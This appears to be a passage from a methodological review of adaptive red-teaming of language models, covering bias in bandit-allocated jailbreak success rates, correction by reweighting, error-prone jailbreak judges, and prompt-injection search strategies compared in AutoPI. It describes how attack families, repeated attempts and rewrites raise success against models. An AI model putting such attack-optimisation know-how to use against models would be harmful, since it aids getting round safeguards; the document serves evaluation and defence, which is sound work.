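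Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing success rates is meaningful only if they estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. In one published comparison they describe, two jailbreaks had success rates of 89% and 31% on a Llama 2 model. The first method drew 392 replies to each request and sent the most promising one to the judge, while the second sent a single reply. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 replies is 98%, so much of the gap may come from the extra attempts.

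Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 requests without a jailbreak to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each. At least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had tested 17 jailbreaks on the same model with about 50 attempts per request, and the best jailbreak scored 88%, though with a different judge.

A tester should publish the allocation rule, the list of attack families and the number of attempts along with the overall success rate. Each family's own rate helps too, because it doesn't depend on the mix of attacks, although adaptive testing also distorts those rates.

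### Why a family's recorded rate is usually too low

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) proved in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that when a rule favours the options that have done best so far, each option's recorded success rate is too low on average.

For example, suppose a tester has three attempts to divide between two attack families that both succeed 50% of the time. The tester tries each family once, then uses the third attempt on whichever did better, or on family 1 if they tie. The first two attempts have four equally likely outcomes.

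| Family 1 | Family 2 | Family 1's rate after one attempt | Family 1's average rate at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 0% | 25% |
| Fails | Succeeds | 0% | 0% |
| Succeeds | Fails | 100% | 75% |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | 100% | 75% |

When family 1 starts with a success, the third attempt on average lowers its rate towards 50%. When both families fail, the third attempt on average raises family 1's rate. But when only family 1 fails, the third attempt goes to family 2, and family 1's rate stays at zero. Family 1's recorded rate therefore averages 43.75%, and so does family 2's.

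Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give an exact formula:

bias = −Cov(recorded rate, number of attempts) / (average number of attempts)

The covariance is positive when a family gets more attempts after a lucky record. In the example it is 0.109, and family 1 gets 1.75 attempts on average, so the bias is −0.0625, which means the measured success rate is on average 6.25 percentage points too low. Shin and colleagues show that Thompson sampling with beta curves has this downward bias when the tester fixes the number of attempts in advance.

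Nie and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling with five options and 100 attempts. In 67% of runs, at least three of the five recorded success rates were too low, compared with about 50% if errors in either direction were equally likely. The bias tends to be largest in short tests, so it is a concern for a tester with 300 attempts to divide among 30 attack families.

Bad luck in a few early attempts can leave an attack family with a recorded success rate that is too low. This error does less harm to the choice of attacks than to the final report, because the wide probability curves of little-tried families partly allow for bad luck when the next attack is chosen. A developer who reads the recorded rates as measurements may mistakenly decide that a family with one success in eight attempts can wait.

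### When the recorded rate is too high

Other testing practices raise the measured success rate above the true one. Suppose a tester tries one attack family on a request until it succeeds, then calculates the rate as one divided by the number of attempts. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success, the calculated rate averages 25.6%, according to a formula from Shin and colleagues. Dividing total successes by total attempts across all requests removes nearly all of this error.

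Reporting only the family that looks best has a similar effect, even under round-robin. If all 30 families have a true rate of 30% and get ten attempts each, the highest recorded rate will average about 61%.

A bandit test can combine these effects, so the overall bias may go either way. Shin and colleagues proved that the bias is always upward for the winner reported by lil'UCB, a form of UCB that stops once one arm is far enough ahead. They left open whether the bias is also upward for winners chosen by other best-arm methods, such as top-two Thompson sampling.

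Ordinary confidence intervals are unreliable too. In a simulation with two equally good arms, *Stable Thompson Sampling* (2025) found that the intervals contained the true rate less often than they should. One reason, which *Optimism Stabilizes Thompson Sampling for Adaptive Inference* (2026) discusses, is that the number of attempts per arm can vary greatly between runs. *Stable Thompson Sampling* corrects the intervals by widening the distributions that the rule samples from, which increases regret modestly.

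### Correcting the rates

A tester can correct for the bias by recording, before each attempt, the probability that the rule would choose each family. Under Thompson sampling, this is the chance that the family has the highest draw. The tester can estimate it by repeating the draws several thousand times, which takes very little computation because no attack has to run.

Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, explain how to use these probabilities. The simplest estimate of a family's success rate is

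(1/T) × Σ Yₜ / eₜ

where T is the total number of attempts, and the sum runs over the attempts that used the family. Yₜ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and eₜ is the recorded probability. A success with a family that had a 5% chance of selection counts as 20 successes, to make up for the 19 times in 20 when the rule would have tried something else.

This removes the bias but can make the estimate very erratic. If a family has a 0.5% chance of selection and succeeds, that one success counts as 200 and adds 67 percentage points to its estimated rate in a test of 300 attempts. Hadad and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of unlikely choices. One version multiplies each attempt's contribution by the square root of eₜ, so the same success counts as 14 instead of 200. It then divides the total by the sum of the square roots instead of by T. Their full method also uses the family's earlier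 results to estimate how it would have done on attempts that went to other families.

The reweighting method needs a minimum selection probability that doesn't shrink too fast. In simulations with three arms, the minimum at attempt t was t^(−0.7)/3. With 30 attack families, the equivalent minimum of t^(−0.7)/30 would guarantee each family an average of only about half an attempt over 300 attempts, and reweighting can't estimate the success rate of a family that was never tried. A fixed minimum of 1% per family would guarantee each an average of three attempts, but would use 30% of the budget.

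An unbiased estimate can have a larger error than a biased one. In tests of 8 to 40 attempts, Nie and colleagues found that simple reweighting gave a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected averages. In Hadad and colleagues' much longer simulations, the uncorrected average also often had the smaller error, but the usual intervals around it were badly misleading when the arms were similar. For a short test, the uncorrected average with a valid interval may be the better choice.

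*Demistifying Inference after Adaptive Experiments* (Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) reviews several ways to get such intervals. One of them, the confidence sequence, gives a wider interval but stays valid no matter when the tester stops. Hadad and colleagues note that it also works for UCB, which chooses deterministically and so has no selection probabilities to record.

A simpler fix is to reserve part of the budget for uniform tests. With 90 of the 300 attempts, the tester can try each family three times on a schedule set in advance. Three attempts are too few to estimate one family's success rate precisely, but all 90 together estimate the round-robin score with a standard error of about four percentage points if that score is near 20%. The bandit rule can use these results too, and the estimate stays unbiased as long as it is calculated only from the scheduled attempts.

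To compare versions of the model, the tester can keep a separate fixed set of attacks and run all of them on each version. But the resulting scores may greatly understate what an adaptive attacker can do. In *AutoPI*, one fixed attack worked in 10.4% of test scenarios, and repeatedly rewriting it raised the figure to 68.2%.

### When the judge rewards failures

None of these repairs helps if the judge's labels are wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation between the true success rate α and the rate that the judge records:

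recorded rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of successful attacks that the judge marks as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attacks that it marks as successes.

Suppose attacks in family D succeed 10% of the time, and the judge recognizes 75% of the successes but wrongly marks 2% of the failures as successes. D's recorded success rate is 0.75 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 9.3%. Attacks in family C never succeed, but the replies to them look alarming, and the judge marks 15% of them as successes. Thompson sampling will therefore come to give C more of the tests than D.

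If Thompson sampling gives C 200 of 300 attempts, the judge will record about 39 successes, but only ten attempts will actually work. With round-robin, the judge would record about 36 successes, and 15 attempts would actually work. Thompson sampling therefore finds fewer real successes despite the higher recorded total, and a larger budget makes the problem worse because C then receives a larger share of the attempts.

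The tester can reverse the formula to correct D's rate: (9.3 − 2) / (75 − 2) = 10%. But applying the same error rates to C gives 18%, which is wrong because the judge makes far more mistakes on C. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each model and jailbreak method. The judge can distort two models' rates differently even when its overall accuracy is the same on both. In one of their examples, two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but it records 46% for one and 60% for the other because it makes different kinds of mistakes.

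Reading a few recorded successes from each leading family takes little time. About four in five of D's successes would be real and none of C's would be, so reading five from each would almost certainly expose the problem. The tester should do this early, while there is still budget to reallocate.

### How bad judges are

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it flagged was harmless. Three general language models generally flagged fewer harmless replies, but caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Adding innocent framing around unchanged harmful text reversed 57% to 100% of these models' verdicts. An attack type that tends to produce replies with such framing could therefore get a low estimated success rate in a bandit rule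 even if it works well.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to audit four judges. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance. The sample was unusually hard because the researchers labelled only replies that another judge had already marked harmful, which left out most plain refusals. But replies marked harmful are the ones that would earn a reward. The errors also vary by attack. On one small model, the Best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

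Best-of-N makes up to 10,000 attempts per request, so the judge has many chances to make a mistake. If the judge wrongly marks 2% of harmless answers as harmful and its errors are independent, a model that never gives a harmful answer will appear to give one on about 10% of requests after five attempts and on about 95% after 150. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore recommends collecting several answers marked as harmful for each request instead of stopping at the first.

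Using more judges only partly solves the problem, because the audit found cases where the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Ziakas and colleagues scored their final results with judges they had not used to reward the attack generators in training. They took the good scores as a sign that the generators had not simply learned to fool the training judge. This check is worthwhile, but it can't detect a mistake that all the judges share.

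False positives are usually more harmful to a bandit rule than missed successes. Suppose a judge catches 40% of real successes and never marks a harmless reply as a success. It will record a 4% success rate for an attack family that works 10% of the time and 2% for one that works 5% of the time. The rule learns more slowly, but the families are still ranked correctly as long as the judge misses the same share of successes in each. This favours the method in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026), which splits the judge's decision into simpler tasks and produces fewer false positives but misses more jailbreaks.

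Judges sometimes disagree because they define success differently rather than because one has made a mistake. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often adopt a definition of success from an earlier dataset or judge without stating it. When it applied eight evaluators to the same replies, the choice of evaluator and cutoff changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which of two models looked more robust.

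### Success rate against breadth

A success rate can be correct without showing how many different attacks work. *AutoPI* tested this in November 2026 with prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its main benchmark, AgentDojo, has 949 scenarios, and a program checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, so the results don't depend on a language model's judgement. *AutoPI* used a catalogue of 34 techniques, divided into 132 sub-techniques, to guide the attacks and measure their variety.

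The table shows three strategies against Qwen3.6-35B. Each stopped work on a scenario at the first success.

| Strategy | Attempts allowed per scenario | Scenarios with a success | Techniques that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One starting attack, then rewrites of it | 601 | 68.2% | 20 |
| The starting attack, then all 132 sub-techniques | 133 | 24.4% | 26 |
| The same sweep, then three rewrites of each failure | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |

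With the same limit of 529 attempts, concentrating on the starting attack succeeded in 67.0% of scenarios, compared with 42.9% for the sweep with rewrites. But concentrating found only 20 techniques, all within the first 100 attempts per scenario, while the sweep found 24 by then and 31 in total. Stopping at the first success probably understates the sweep's breadth, since it tried techniques late in the order less often.

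These strategies are closer to the two extremes that a bandit rule has to choose between than to a bandit rule itself, and they show how much a tester can lose at either extreme. The best choice also depends on the starting attack. On a second benchmark, the same starting attack initially failed in all 41 scenarios. Rewriting it broke 12 scenarios within 529 attempts, while the sweep broke 14 and found more kinds of weakness. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model, each strategy succeeded in six of 97 scenarios, but the concentrated attack did so with five techniques and the sweep with nine.

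*AutoPI* also cites figures from an earlier system, ASPIRE, in which a search that only exploited had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities, while one that only explored had a rate of 40.0% and found 81. Defences also ranked differently on the two measures. Of the three that ASPIRE tested, PI-Guard lowered the success rate most, but MELON removed more of the vulnerabilities (18.8% compared with PI-Guard's 12.5%).

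Developers often repair models by training them on the attacks that worked, so the range of those attacks matters. In another study that *AutoPI* cites, adding attacks clustered around two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen attack family from 25.7% to 30.7%.

An adaptive search can miss the most effective technique. According to Google DeepMind figures in *AutoPI*, a general adaptive attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 40% of scenarios within 150 attempts, but an attacker restricted to one technique broke it in 64%. So testers can't treat an adaptive test's success rate as an upper limit on what attackers could achieve.

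### Trivial and grave failures

A reward of 0 or 1 counts trivial and grave failures equally, and some benchmark requests are hardly harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests that an earlier study had written to violate OpenAI's policy on political activities, and judged that answering only one of them would clearly break the policy. A bandit rule that also chooses the requests, like the one Zymet and colleagues tested, may come to favour requests like the other nine.

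Owiredu-Ashley's *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (July 2026) proposes a scale from L0 to L6 for the actions of AI agents. The level depends on whether the action was reversible, affected another party or gave the agent more privileges. In a test of four models and two defences, one defence had an attack success rate of zero but let information leak to another party through a tool it didn't filter. A bandit rule with a 0/1 reward for attack success would not have counted that leak.

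To use such a scale as a fractional reward in Thompson sampling, a tester first has to turn its levels into numbers. Suppose family A succeeds 60% of the time, always at level 1, and family B succeeds 8% of the time, always at level 6. If the levels are scored in equal steps from 0 to 1, A averages 0.10 per attempt and B averages 0.08, so Thompson sampling will still tend to try A more often. If a level-6 failure counts as 100 times as bad as a level-1 failure, A averages only 0.006 and B still averages 0.08, so B will tend to be tried more often. The scale ranks failures but doesn't measure how much worse one is than another, so the tester has to decide that before the test begins.

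Counting only grave failures as successes avoids the need for weights but makes rewards rarer. Family B would have a 43% chance of producing no grave failure in ten attempts, and Thompson sampling might then stop selecting it, even though it matters most.
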